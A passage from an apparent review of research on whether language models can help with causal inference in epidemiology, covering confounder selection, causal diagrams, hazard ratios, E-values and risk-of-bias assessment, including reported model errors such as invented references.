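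A model's "yes" answers are informative only if the model accepts real confounders more often than non-confounders. A model that answered "yes" to 90% of the variables at random would catch 90% of the real confounders, but it would also accept 90% of the non-confounders. For Claude with the indirect question, Huntington-Klein and Murray put the chance of a "confounder" label at 80% to 86% for variables that experts had selected and 65% to 74% for those they had rejected. (Both ranges lie below Claude's overall rate of 90%, so they must rest on a stricter count, perhaps of variables that got the label every time.) If half of the candidates on a list were real confounders, a "yes" at the midpoints of those ranges would raise the chance that a given variable was a confounder from 50% to only 54%.

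This result is partly due to the indirect scoring rule, which counted a variable as a confounder even when the model answered that the variable's relations with pill-taking and death were statistical and not causal. Under that rule, yellow fingertips would count as a confounder wherever smoking did.

The answer key also depends on facts that the models didn't have. The prompts described people assigned to "a certain medication X" and mentioned neither the heart attacks nor the placebo. Twenty-five of the 60 non-confounders are side effects or chemical traces of the trial's active drugs, such as itching and black stools. An inert pill doesn't cause these, but a patient on a real drug might well stop taking it because of black stools, which can be a sign of dangerous bleeding. Cigarette smoking is on the experts' list, yet cigarettes per day is counted as a non-confounder because the trial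 recorded it for only some of the men. Huntington-Klein and Murray acknowledge that they can't prove the experts right where a model disagrees.

The missing context also matters for illnesses and drugs recorded during follow-up. The 2016 reanalysis added ten of these, such as heart failure, and adjusting for information of this kind removed most of the remaining gap in mortality. Claude and o1-preview labelled fewer than half of the ten as confounders on the direct question, which would have been a serious omission in the real analysis. But with a real drug, an illness that begins after treatment might be one of the drug's effects, and ordinary adjustment for it would be a mistake.

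The same model sometimes gave different answers to the same question, which no fault in the answer key can explain. Moving "not sure" from the end of the options to the beginning also changed the results. Huntington-Klein and Murray sorted variables by whether the model labelled them confounders never, sometimes or always, and 37% of the variables changed category under the new order for Claude and 66% for GPT-4o. These figures exaggerate the effect of the order, because some variables would change category by chance. Even with identical wording, a variable labelled a confounder 95% of the time would land in different categories in two batches of ten nearly half the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the complete reversals between never and always, which affected about 8 of the 172 variables for Claude and 28 for GPT-4o.

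Nobody seems to have published a repeat on 2026 models, although the code is public and designed for reuse. Gao and colleagues tested newer models but did not score the models' choice of confounders.

### Drawing the whole diagram

An analyst needs to know which variables affect which, as well as having a list of possible confounders. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed* (*Clinical Epidemiology*, 2025), Aziz and Brookhart had GPT-4o and o1 draw causal diagrams for a hypothetical study of statins and heart disease. They tried four kinds of prompt on GPT-4o and one on o1, three times each, which gave 15 diagrams. Both researchers rated each diagram.

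Fourteen of the 15 diagrams were free of loops, as a causal diagram must be. To judge completeness, the researchers checked for seven items from a standard heart-disease risk score: age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. Seven diagrams had six of the items, and none had race. Aziz and Brookhart stress that omission because heart disease differs between racial groups in ways that a study could miss. Six diagrams, including all three by o1, omitted cholesterol. That is arguably the worse omission for this question, because high cholesterol is a main reason for prescribing a statin.

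The one diagram with a loop had a double-headed arrow between statins and cholesterol. Each influences the other over time, and drawing cholesterol twice, before and after treatment, would remove the loop. The model's output evidently included the relevant medical facts but not in a valid diagram.

References were unreliable. When the prompt included a worked example, GPT-4o supplied 31 references over three runs, and six of the works did not exist.

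A risk score is a weak standard for judging whether a diagram is complete, because it lists what predicts heart disease but not what leads people to take statins. A diagram could include all seven items and still omit health-consciousness, which produces the healthy-user effect. The researchers also did not score each arrow or compare the diagrams with ones drawn by epidemiologists.

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) scored 12 open models on the individual arrows in six published causal diagrams, several of them medical. For every ordered pair of variables, they asked the models whether the first directly causes the second. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 to the newer Gemma 4, and none was a leading commercial system.

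The models again gave too many "yes" answers. On a diagram about COVID-19, the five larger models found 55% of the real arrows on average, and 41% of the arrows they proposed were real. On Hepar2, a larger medical diagram, they found 59% of the real arrows, but only 9% of the arrows they proposed were real. Most pairs in a large diagram have no arrow between them, so even a moderate rate of false alarms produces many more false arrows than correct ones.

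The models were more likely to draw a false causal arrow between two variables when the first causes the second only indirectly, or when the real arrow runs the other way. They did so for 40% of indirect pairs and 36% of reversed pairs, against 28% of other pairs with no arrow. Virus exposure and a positive test are an indirect pair, because exposure leads to infection, which leads to the positive test. The models stated at least 80% confidence in more than four-fifths of the indirect and reversed errors. When choosing confounders, mistaking an indirect cause for a direct one often does little harm. But a reversed arrow can make a common effect look like a common cause, and the analyst will then wrongly adjust for it.

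### The "causal parrots" argument

Huntington-Klein and Murray wanted to know whether a model could repeat what experts had already written, and did not assume that it could reason about causes. That possibility is central to the argument of *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), which starts from a mathematical result called the causal hierarchy theorem. According to the theorem, no amount of observing a system can determine what would happen if someone changed it, unless causal assumptions are added. Training a model on more data would therefore seem not to help it answer causal questions.

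Zečević and colleagues point out that language models can learn causal claims from text that states them. A table of altitudes and temperatures doesn't show which affects the other, but an encyclopedia states that it gets colder as one climbs. A system that learns which words tend to go together can repeat that statement and answer correctly without having analysed any measurements. It will pick up false statements in the same way. The researchers conjecture that language models give correct causal answers only by such repetition, and conclude that the models "cannot be causal".

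The loophole is one way a model could get causal answers right, but there may be others. Zečević and colleagues concede that tracing the causal statements behind a model's answers would be close to impossible. Their experiments don't settle the matter either. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45% and GPT-4 scored 100%. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training, and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 75%. The swapped-diagram experiment by Sun and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because the right answer depended on a diagram that the model had only just received.

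Others replied that repetition may be good enough. Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft Research argued at a 2024 workshop on the question that models can help with applied causal work even if their abilities don't fully generalise (AIhub, *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 2*, 2024). Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, had earlier dismissed large models as "castles in the air". In an interview with Amstat News (2023), he granted that one can learn a lot of causal information from books, but maintained that humans differ in having an innate causal model to update. Doctors mostly know that smoking causes lung cancer because they read it, and a model that accurately repeated its training text would be valuable for a task like listing confounders.

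Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, are more restrictive. They want models only to help search for causal diagrams that fit the data, without influencing whether an arrow exists or which way it points. One of their reasons is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas each variable in a causal diagram depends only on its direct causes. This argument is weak. As they note, any sequence can be broken down word by word, so the procedure doesn't limit what a model can represent. For example, if rain affects an outcome only by wetting the ground, a model that takes both into account can learn that rain adds no information beyond whether the ground is wet. They make a stronger point about evidence by showing that prompts containing part of the right answer can inflate a model's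 results.

Experiments suggest that models rely heavily on familiar content to identify causal relations. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, studied models whose training data can be inspected, and found that they recognise causal relations better when those relations occur often in the data. Akiba (2026), in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*, gave a model the same numbers labelled with meaningful names and with codes. The model reliably chose the right causal structure when the names were meaningful, but often went wrong with codes. The models in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) did equally well on sentences they had and had not seen in training, but they were close to guessing on both, so this result is only weak evidence against a role for memory.

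If models mostly draw on familiar content, they should work best on much-studied questions such as statins and heart disease, where experts need the least help. A new drug or pollutant would be a harder test. Models' suggestions can still be useful when a person vets them. For instance, they can be candidates for the hidden confounders in a sensitivity analysis. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tries this on four published studies.

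### Do models know the correlations?

A model that only repeats causal statements might still be unable to predict the raw associations in health data. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues used data on 80,000 adults from NHANES, the American health survey, to compute 115,056 correlations between exposures and bodily measurements. They then asked an OpenAI model to predict a sample of 1,500. In their summary, they identify the model as ChatGPT-4o in one place and as a version of o1 in another.

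A third of the correlations in the sample passed a strict test of statistical significance, a third passed only a looser test, and a third passed neither. The model predicted the direction correctly for 65% of the first group and 43% of the second. It rated its evidence as high for only 23 pairs and got 73% of them right. It rated 1,233 pairs as borderline and got 12% of them right. Guessing at random between "positive" and "negative" would be right about 50% of the time, so the scoring must have allowed a third answer, such as no association. The researchers could not verify 41% of the 1,500 references the model cited.

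These figures measure agreement with associations, including confounded ones. Suppose people switch to diet drinks after learning that they have high blood sugar. The survey would then link diet drinks with high blood sugar, and a model that reasoned correctly about what the drinks do to the body would be marked wrong. So a model's score, whether low or high, does not show whether it knows the causes.

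Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested models' knowledge of frequencies more widely, with 169 tasks from ten American datasets on health, work, education and crime. A typical question asks how likely it is that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means they are no better than an uninformed guess. The best open models averaged between 17 and 41, depending on the type of task and question. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of 63 tasks, but both scored below 46, which is what a model would score by giving the overall average for every group. On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 0, it still scored 0 with access to web search.

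The scoring is harsh for uncommon outcomes. If 10% of a group has diabetes, always answering 0% counts as an uninformed guess and is off by 10 points. An answer of 20% is off by the same amount, so it also scores 0, while 5% scores 50. Models had to choose from ranges five points wide, each scored at its midpoint, so the best possible answer here, 7.5% or 12.5%, earns only 75. Even so, a model that can't beat the overall average has little usable knowledge of how risk varies between groups.

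Plečko and colleagues conclude from this that a model with the wrong frequencies can't be guaranteed to get causal effects right, because estimating an effect from observational data requires both a causal diagram and the correct frequencies. That is true of numerical estimates that a model produces from memory, but it has little bearing on naming confounders. An epidemiologist can know that smoking confounds a comparison without knowing what share of 45-year-olds smoke, and will take the share from the data. Causal knowledge can also come directly from trials. Someone who doesn't know how many women take hormones can still learn from the Women's Health Initiative's report that combined hormone therapy did not protect the heart.

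### Checking a causal claim against the literature

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models directly about 17 causal claims concerning diabetic patients who return to the emergency room, for example that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported and six unsupported. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were at least a year old when the results came out that September.

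Most of the models accepted all 11 supported claims and rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. Five models got 12 of the 17 right, one more than accepting every claim would have scored. Llama 4 Maverick did best with 14. With only six unsupported claims, the differences between models mean little, though the tendency to answer "yes" matches what Huntington-Klein and Murray found in 2024.

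Each model had to cite three papers for every claim it accepted. The eight models cited 369 papers in total, of which 103 were real.

| Model | Real papers among those cited | Real papers that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 of 48 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26 of 48 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 46 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 of 45 | 11 |
| Gemini Flash | 7 of 48 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 of 42 | 1 |
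| Qwen | 5 of 46 | 3 |
| Mistral | 0 of 46 | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick had the best verdicts but almost the worst references, so a correct verdict did not indicate that the cited evidence existed. At least half of the models reported answering from memory alone, and an assistant that searches the literature should invent far fewer papers.

Of the 103 real papers, 67 supported the claim and seven reported only an association. The models could sometimes distinguish the two well. Gemini 2.5 Pro found papers linking high blood fats to vaccination rates, but it rejected a claim involving high blood fats and dismissed the link as confounded by age, other illnesses and use of health care. Those confounders fit the case because people who see doctors regularly are more likely to have both a blood test and a vaccination.

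## Can models read a hazard ratio without reading too much into it?

Naming a confounder does not settle whether it is strong enough to explain an association. That depends partly on the size of the association, which studies that follow people over time usually report as a hazard ratio. A group's hazard is its event rate among people who have not yet had the event. In the invented example below, 20% of the surviving unexposed people die each year, compared with 40% of the surviving exposed people. (Published studies measure the hazard from moment to moment instead of year by year, but the logic is the same.)

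| Year | Deaths among unexposed survivors | Deaths among exposed survivors | Hazard ratio | Ratio of total deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 2 | 400 to 200, or 2.00 |
| 2 | 160 of 800 | 240 of 600 | 2 | 640 to 360, or 1.78 |
| 3 | 128 of 640 | 144 of 360 | 2 | 784 to 488, or 1.61 |

The hazard ratio is 2 every year, but after three years the exposed people are only 1.6 times as likely to have died as the unexposed. The exposed group has fewer survivors left to die, so the ratio of risks falls over time. If everyone in both groups eventually dies, it reaches 1.

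Readers often mistake a hazard ratio for a ratio of risks. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) gives the example of a cancer drug with a hazard ratio of 0.5, which a summary might describe as halving the risk of recurrence or death. If 5% of untreated patients have a recurrence or die each year, the ratio of risks after five years is 0.53. The error is small here, but it grows with longer follow-up and more frequent events.

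### Relative and absolute risk

Another mistake is to read a relative figure as an absolute one. A hazard ratio of 1.2 means a 20% higher rate of disease, not a 20-percentage-point increase in risk. The increase in risk depends on the baseline risk, which is the risk without the exposure. If the hazard ratio stays constant over time, the exposed group's chance of avoiding the disease is the unexposed group's chance raised to the power of the hazard ratio. With a baseline risk of 20%, that chance falls from 0.8 to 0.8^1.2, or about 0.765, so the risk rises to about 23.5%.

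| | Risk without the exposure | Risk with the exposure | Extra cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.10% | 0.12% | 2 |
| Common disease | 20% | 23.5% | about 350 |

The same ratio can therefore mean one extra case among 5,000 exposed people or one among 29. *Standardised survival probabilities* warns that a statistically significant hazard ratio can go with a difference in survival too small to matter to patients. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) includes a warning that doctors, patients and insurers may be more enthusiastic about a preventive treatment when they see its benefit in relative terms.

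The most serious misreading is to treat the hazard ratio as a causal effect. The invented vitamin had a ratio of 0.54 even though it did nothing. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out confounding, because it accounts only for chance.

### When the ratio changes over time

A hazard ratio can mislead readers about an effect even in a randomised trial, as Miguel Hernán argued in a 2010 commentary. A harmful exposure kills the most susceptible people first, so the exposed people who survive are increasingly the hardy ones.

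Suppose an exposed group and an unexposed group each contain 1,000 people, half of whom have a hidden weakness. The exposure doubles everybody's yearly risk of death, from 10% to 20% for people without the weakness and from 40% to 80% for people with it. In the first year 500 exposed and 250 unexposed people die, a ratio of 2. This leaves only 100 people with the weakness in the exposed group, compared with 300 in the unexposed group. In the second year 160 of the 500 exposed survivors die (32%) and 165 of the 750 unexposed survivors die (22%), so the ratio drops to 1.45. In the third year it is 1.22, although the exposure still doubles each survivor's risk. With a stronger hidden weakness, the ratio could fall below 1, making a harmful exposure look protective.

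Hernán's example was the Women's Health Initiative's trial of combined hormones. In one analysis, the hazard ratio for coronary disease was 1.24 overall, but it fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) doubted that hidden susceptibility could explain such a large fall. They simulated trials of the same size, with a constant true hazard ratio of 1.81 and a hidden factor that multiplied the hazard by 25. Only one of 6,000 simulated trials had an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and none had a final ratio as low as 0.70.

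Few women in the trial had a coronary event, which limits how far the loss of susceptible women could distort the ratio. A better explanation for part of the decline is that 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them. That can't explain all of it, because women who kept taking them had an overall ratio of 1.50, still below 1.81. Chance may also have contributed, since the confidence interval around 0.70 ran from 0.42 to 1.14.

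Statisticians disagree about whether a hazard ratio from a trial measures a causal effect. In *How to interpret hazard ratios*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) argue that it measures a causal effect for a population. It compares the death rates among survivors under two policies, treating everyone and treating nobody, and both rates follow from the survival times that each policy would produce. They accept that the ratio is not the factor by which treatment changes an individual's hazard. In their example, a drug halves every patient's hazard, but the ratio for the whole trial rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, then returns towards 0.5 once the high-risk patients in both arms have died.

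Dumas and Stensrud object that the survivors in the two arms are different kinds of people, so comparing them does not straightforwardly compare the treatments. Both sides accept the arithmetic and disagree mostly about what should count as a causal effect. Both also find the chance of survival at a stated time, such as five years, easier to interpret.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

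The E-value measures how much hidden confounding it would take to explain away an association. It builds on the argument that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used against Fisher's suggestion that a gene might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose that an exposure does nothing, but a hidden factor is *a* times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people and multiplies the risk of disease by *b*. If a share *p* of the exposed have the factor, a share *p*/*a* of the unexposed do. Compared with people who lack the factor, the average risk is 1 + *p*(*b* − 1) times as high among the exposed and 1 + (*p*/*a*)(*b* − 1) times as high among the unexposed. Dividing the first by the second gives the false association. It grows with *p*, so it is largest when every exposed person has the factor (*p* = 1), where it equals

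*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that this "bounding factor" is the most that hidden confounding can inflate a risk ratio. Their proof also covers a confounder with many levels, several confounders at once, and confounders that change the exposure's effect.

The E-value is the strength *x* at which the bounding factor equals the observed risk ratio, RR, when *a* and *b* are both *x*. Setting *x*²/(2*x* − 1) = RR and solving for *x* gives

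E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 1.2, the E-value is 1.69, so a factor could account for the whole association if it were 1.69 times as common among the exposed and raised the risk 1.69-fold. Many ordinary features of people's lives are linked that strongly to both exposure and risk. A ratio below 1 has to be inverted before calculating its E-value.

For the vitamin's ratio of 0.54, the E-value is about 3.1. The actual confounder, a lack of health-consciousness, was four times as common among non-users and tripled the risk of death. Its bounding factor is 3 × 4 / (3 + 4 − 1) = 2, which exceeds the inverted ratio of 1.86, so it is strong enough to explain the association. The threefold risk is below the E-value, but the fourfold difference between users and non-users makes up for it. At least one of the two must reach the E-value for a confounder to explain the association.

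Cornfield's inequality is a weaker condition that follows from the same formula. The bounding factor never exceeds *a* or *b*, so each strength must be at least as large as the observed ratio to explain it fully. In one early study, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a gene would need both strengths to be at least 10.73. Two strengths of exactly 10.73 would give a bounding factor of only 5.63, leaving a ratio of 1.91 unexplained. If the two strengths were equal, each would have to be at least 20.95 to explain the full ratio.

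The formula needs a risk ratio. A hazard ratio can stand in for one when few people have the event by the end of follow-up, and *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* puts the limit at 15%. For commoner outcomes, it recommends first converting the hazard ratio (HR) to an approximate risk ratio:

RR ≈ (1 − 0.5^√HR) / (1 − 0.5^√(1/HR)).

A hazard ratio of 2 then becomes a risk ratio of about 1.6, and the E-value drops from 3.4 to 2.6. The 15% limit is a convention. Dumas and Stensrud compare two hypothetical trials at a five-year risk of 10%. The hazard ratio and the risk ratio differ by less than 2% in the trial where the drug helps half the patients, but by more than 2% where it helps all of them.

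### Objections to the E-value

Anyone can calculate the E-value from the ratio, so one complaint is that it contains nothing new. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, agree, but reply that few people can do the calculation in their heads. They give the example of two studies that both find a ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. The E-values for the interval limits nearest to 1 are 1.24 and 1.49, so a fairly weak confounder could make the first result compatible with no effect, while the second would need a stronger one.

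A harder objection is that several confounders together can easily exceed a large E-value. Old, poor and frail people may well have five times the death rate of young, rich and healthy people. VanderWeele and colleagues concede this, but respond that a study missing so many important confounders can't answer the causal question anyway. They also don't offer a cut-off for a reassuring E-value. An E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide, where risk factors with ratios of 5 or 10 are well known.

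The E-value also measures only how robust a result is to confounding. In the immortal time example, a useless drug appeared to cut mortality from 27% to 11%. The ratio of those two risks has an E-value of 4.3, which looks reassuring, but the bias came from misclassified time, not from a confounder.

In practice, researchers often use E-values to dismiss doubts. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings, and their E-values overlapped with those in papers with more confident conclusions. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) reports that 33 of the 87 papers gave no E-value for the confidence interval. It recommends giving one, naming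 the likely confounders, and comparing the E-value with the strength of known risk factors.

Two papers show how E-values can be overinterpreted. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* reports a hazard ratio of 1.39 for inappropriate use of certain stomach drugs. It treats the E-value of 2.12 as a sign of robustness, although the E-value for the confidence limit is only 1.16. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver* treats 1.25 as the usual minimum E-value for a causal relationship, a threshold that a risk ratio of only 1.05 would meet.

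Blum and colleagues warned that easy automation of E-values could worsen the handling of confounding. Language models make the calculation even easier and can also write the interpretation.

### A test of models on E-values

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, from March 2026, tested ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer versions of all four have since come out. The researchers took 11 associations from four published studies and gave the models the exposure, the outcome, the measured confounders and the ratio. The prompt told each model to act as an expert in epidemiology and causal inference, and set it these tasks:

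- Calculate the E-value, without being shown the formula.
- Judge the association in the light of Cornfield's inequality and the E-value.
- State whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain the association away.
- Name three potential unmeasured confounders.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini matched all 11 published E-values. The article itself prints a formula that fails for ratios below 1. For a ratio of 0.80 that formula gives 1.2, but all three models gave the correct answer, 1.81. DeepSeek got all 11 slightly wrong, by between 0.01 and 0.23, and ten of its values were too high, which makes a finding look more robust than it is. The answer key used the basic formula throughout, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would convert a hazard ratio first when needed.

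The table gives the verdicts on seven of the 11 associations. DeepSeek is left out because it answered "possibly" every time.

| Association | Ratio | E-value | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial pollutants (PCBs) and high blood pressure | 2.41 | 4.25 | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| Ever smoking and lung scarring | 2.13 | 3.69 | unlikely | unlikely | possibly |
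| Mother's smoking and lung scarring | 1.34 | 2.02 | possibly | possibly | possibly |
| 20% drop in body mass index and back pain | 0.77 | 1.92 | possibly | possibly | possibly |
| Two Alzheimer's drugs against donepezil alone, five-year survival | 1.09 | 1.39 | possibly | highly likely | highly likely |
| Two Alzheimer's drugs against no drug, five-year survival | 1.06 | 1.33 | highly likely | highly likely | highly likely |
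| 5% drop in body mass index and back pain | 0.94 | 1.32 | possibly | highly likely | possibly |

Some of the models' verdicts are more cautious than the published ones. The smoking study concluded that confounding was not a very plausible explanation for any of its three associations, including a ratio of 1.26 for smoking in the household. All four models answered "possibly" for the household association.

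The researchers see it as a strength that the models' verdicts follow the size of the E-value. But two cut-offs, such as 3 and 1.5, would reproduce all 11 of Claude's verdicts without any knowledge of the medical subject. Other cut-offs would reproduce all but one of ChatGPT's verdicts and all but one of Gemini's. VanderWeele and colleagues declined to set such cut-offs because the meaning of an E-value depends on the subject. The models may have considered the subject as well, but these results can't show whether they did. The models also judged the associations without confidence intervals, although the Alzheimer's study had published E-values for its interval limits, which were as low as 1.14.

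A further check could be whether models notice a mislabeled exposure. The article's summary of the Alzheimer's study, which the prompts drew on, lists "no drug treatment" as the exposure, with a ratio of 1.064 for survival. Taken literally, this means untreated patients lived longer. In the original study, *Combined use of Donepezil and Memantine increases the probability of five-year survival*, the ratio compares patients on both drugs with untreated patients. The error doesn't affect the E-value, and the article doesn't mention any model questioning it.

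### The confounders they suggested

The researchers judged all the suggested confounders plausible, but no independent experts rated them. Some were specific to the study. For the Alzheimer's drugs, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini named disease severity, which affects both what doctors prescribe and how long patients live. ChatGPT named diet, sleep and stress, which would fit almost any study. For the pollutants, Claude named how often people eat fish and where the fish comes from. This was a good suggestion because eating fish can expose people to PCBs and also affects health in other ways.

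Other suggestions were doubtful. Claude and Gemini suggested respiratory infections as a confounder of smoking and lung scarring, but smoking itself makes such infections more likely, so adjusting for later ones could hide part of its effect. Gemini's list for the Alzheimer's study included adherence to treatment, which comes after the choice of drug and so can't have caused it. None of the lists mentions that a patient has to live long enough to be prescribed a second drug. If follow-up starts before that prescription, immortal time bias could favour the combination. The prompt asked only for confounders, so this omission is weak evidence of what the models would notice if asked for any source of bias.

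Few tests seem to cover the more basic skills of telling a hazard ratio from a risk ratio, converting a relative figure into an absolute one, and recognizing that a narrow confidence interval is not evidence against confounding. Any model that can calculate an E-value unaided can probably do the arithmetic. Finding the right baseline risk may be harder, since GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse in Plečko and colleagues' tests than giving every group the overall average. A useful test would therefore supply a hazard ratio without a baseline risk and check whether the model asks for the missing number or makes one up.

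## Do models find the same flaws in a study as expert reviewers?

An E-value covers only confounding, but expert reviewers also look for other flaws. In a systematic review, they gather all the research on a question and assess each study's risk of bias before combining the results. A risk-of-bias assessment is a structured rating of how far a study's design could have distorted its result. Published reviews contain thousands of these assessments, so researchers can give a model the same study and the same form, then compare its ratings with the reviewers'.

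### How reviewers rate a study

ROBINS-I is the standard tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies of treatments. Reviewers imagine a randomised trial that would answer the study's question, then judge how far the study's result could differ from that trial's. They rate seven types of bias, called domains.

| Domain | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Confounding | Health-conscious people are more likely to take the vitamin |
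| Selection of participants | The study compares women already on hormones with women who never took them, and so misses early heart attacks |
| Classification of interventions | Patients report past drug use from memory, and those who fell ill remember more of it |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Patients on one of the drugs also get better care in other ways |
| Missing data | The sickest patients stop coming to appointments |
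| Measurement of outcomes | Doctors who know who takes the drug look harder for its side effects |
| Selection of the reported result | Researchers run ten analyses and publish the most striking one |

Each domain gets a rating of low, moderate, serious or critical risk, or "no information". For confounding, reviewers reach the rating in steps:

1. Before reading the study, they list the important confounders for the question, ideally with a specialist's help.
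2. They decide whether confounding is possible at all, which it nearly always is without randomisation.
3. They check whether people switched or stopped treatment for reasons connected with their health. If so, the analysis may need to adjust for health during follow-up, as Murray and Hernán did in the Coronary Drug Project.
4. They check whether the analysis adjusted for every confounder on the list, and whether the study measured each one well.
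5. They check that it did not adjust for anything the treatment could have changed, such as cholesterol after starting a statin.

A "low" rating means the study is as trustworthy on this point as a good randomised trial, which is why few observational studies earn it. A study that measured all the important confounders well and adjusted for them gets "moderate". If an important confounder is missing or badly measured, the rating is "serious". The invented vitamin study would get "serious" even after adjustment, because its questionnaire misclassified a fifth of the participants.

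A study's overall risk-of-bias rating is normally that of its worst-rated domain. *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, a review of software for setting insulin doses, applies the second version of ROBINS-I this way.

The Newcastle-Ottawa Scale is simpler. Reviewers can give a cohort study up to nine stars: four for how it selected participants, two for the comparability of the groups and three for how it followed them up. One comparability star is for adjusting for the factor that reviewers consider most important, and the other is for adjusting for any additional factor. The Nurses' Health Study could earn both by adjusting for age and smoking, even if it didn't adjust for other confounders.

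### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who rate most studies "low" will often agree even if they guess. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each rate 90 of 100 studies "low" and 10 "high", and they give the same rating to 90 studies. If each had assigned those 90 "low" and 10 "high" ratings at random, both would be expected to say "low" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of studies and "high" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

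Kappa can look poor when nearly all the studies belong in one category. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement between two categories as 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of "high" ratings. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and AC1 is 0.88.

| Ratings of 100 studies | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer rates 50 "high"; both choose the same 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
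| Each reviewer rates 10 "high"; both choose the same 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| One reviewer rates 10 "high", the other none | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 |

AC1 also has a weakness, because a reviewer who never finds a flaw can score 0.89 if flaws are rare (last row).

### How often experts agree with each other

A model can't consistently match experts who disagree among themselves. Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, measured how often systematic reviews agreed on 171 studies that more than one review had rated with ROBINS-I. The reviews gave the same overall rating 63.0% of the time and the same confounding rating 60.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40 for both. Across the tool's domains, agreement ranged from 54.9% for missing data to 70.3% for deviations from intended interventions.

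Those figures are worse than they look, because each published rating was probably already a compromise between two reviewers. A model that reproduced one team's overall ratings perfectly would still match the other team only 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since two reviews can ask slightly different questions about the same study. Some also arises because the tool is hard to use. Saadi and colleagues cite one study in which a single assessment took up to seven hours at first and three hours with practice, and another in which training improved agreement.

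The Newcastle-Ottawa scale is simpler than ROBINS-I, but raters don't reliably agree more when they use it. In one comparison of Newcastle-Ottawa ratings by systematic reviewers and by the rated studies' own authors, kappa for each item was between −0.06 and 0.15. In a different sample of studies, kappa was 0.52 for both tools.

### Models using ROBINS-I

In an early test, *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews* (Hasan, Saadi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 gave the same overall ROBINS-I rating as human reviewers 61% of the time. This is close to the 63% agreement between human teams, but that figure comes from a separate study, so the comparison is loose. Hasan and colleagues concluded that a human reviewer should still rate each study independently.

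A Mayo Clinic team that included Wang, Murad and Rajjo ran a harder test in 2026. They began with 171 non-randomised studies that two human teams had already rated, apparently the same 171, and used only the ratings on which both teams agreed. Claude, Gemini and GPT each assessed every study twice. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) identifies the versions as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Fast and GPT-5.2 Instant, all of which have successors.

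Wang and colleagues measured reliability as agreement between a model's two runs, and accuracy as agreement with the human reviewers. They calculated accuracy only where the two runs matched.

| | Agreement between the two runs, by domain | Agreement with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79.5% to 98.0% | 14.4% to 68.5% |
| Gemini | 76.7% to 100% | 40.0% overall; 79.6% for deviations from intended interventions |
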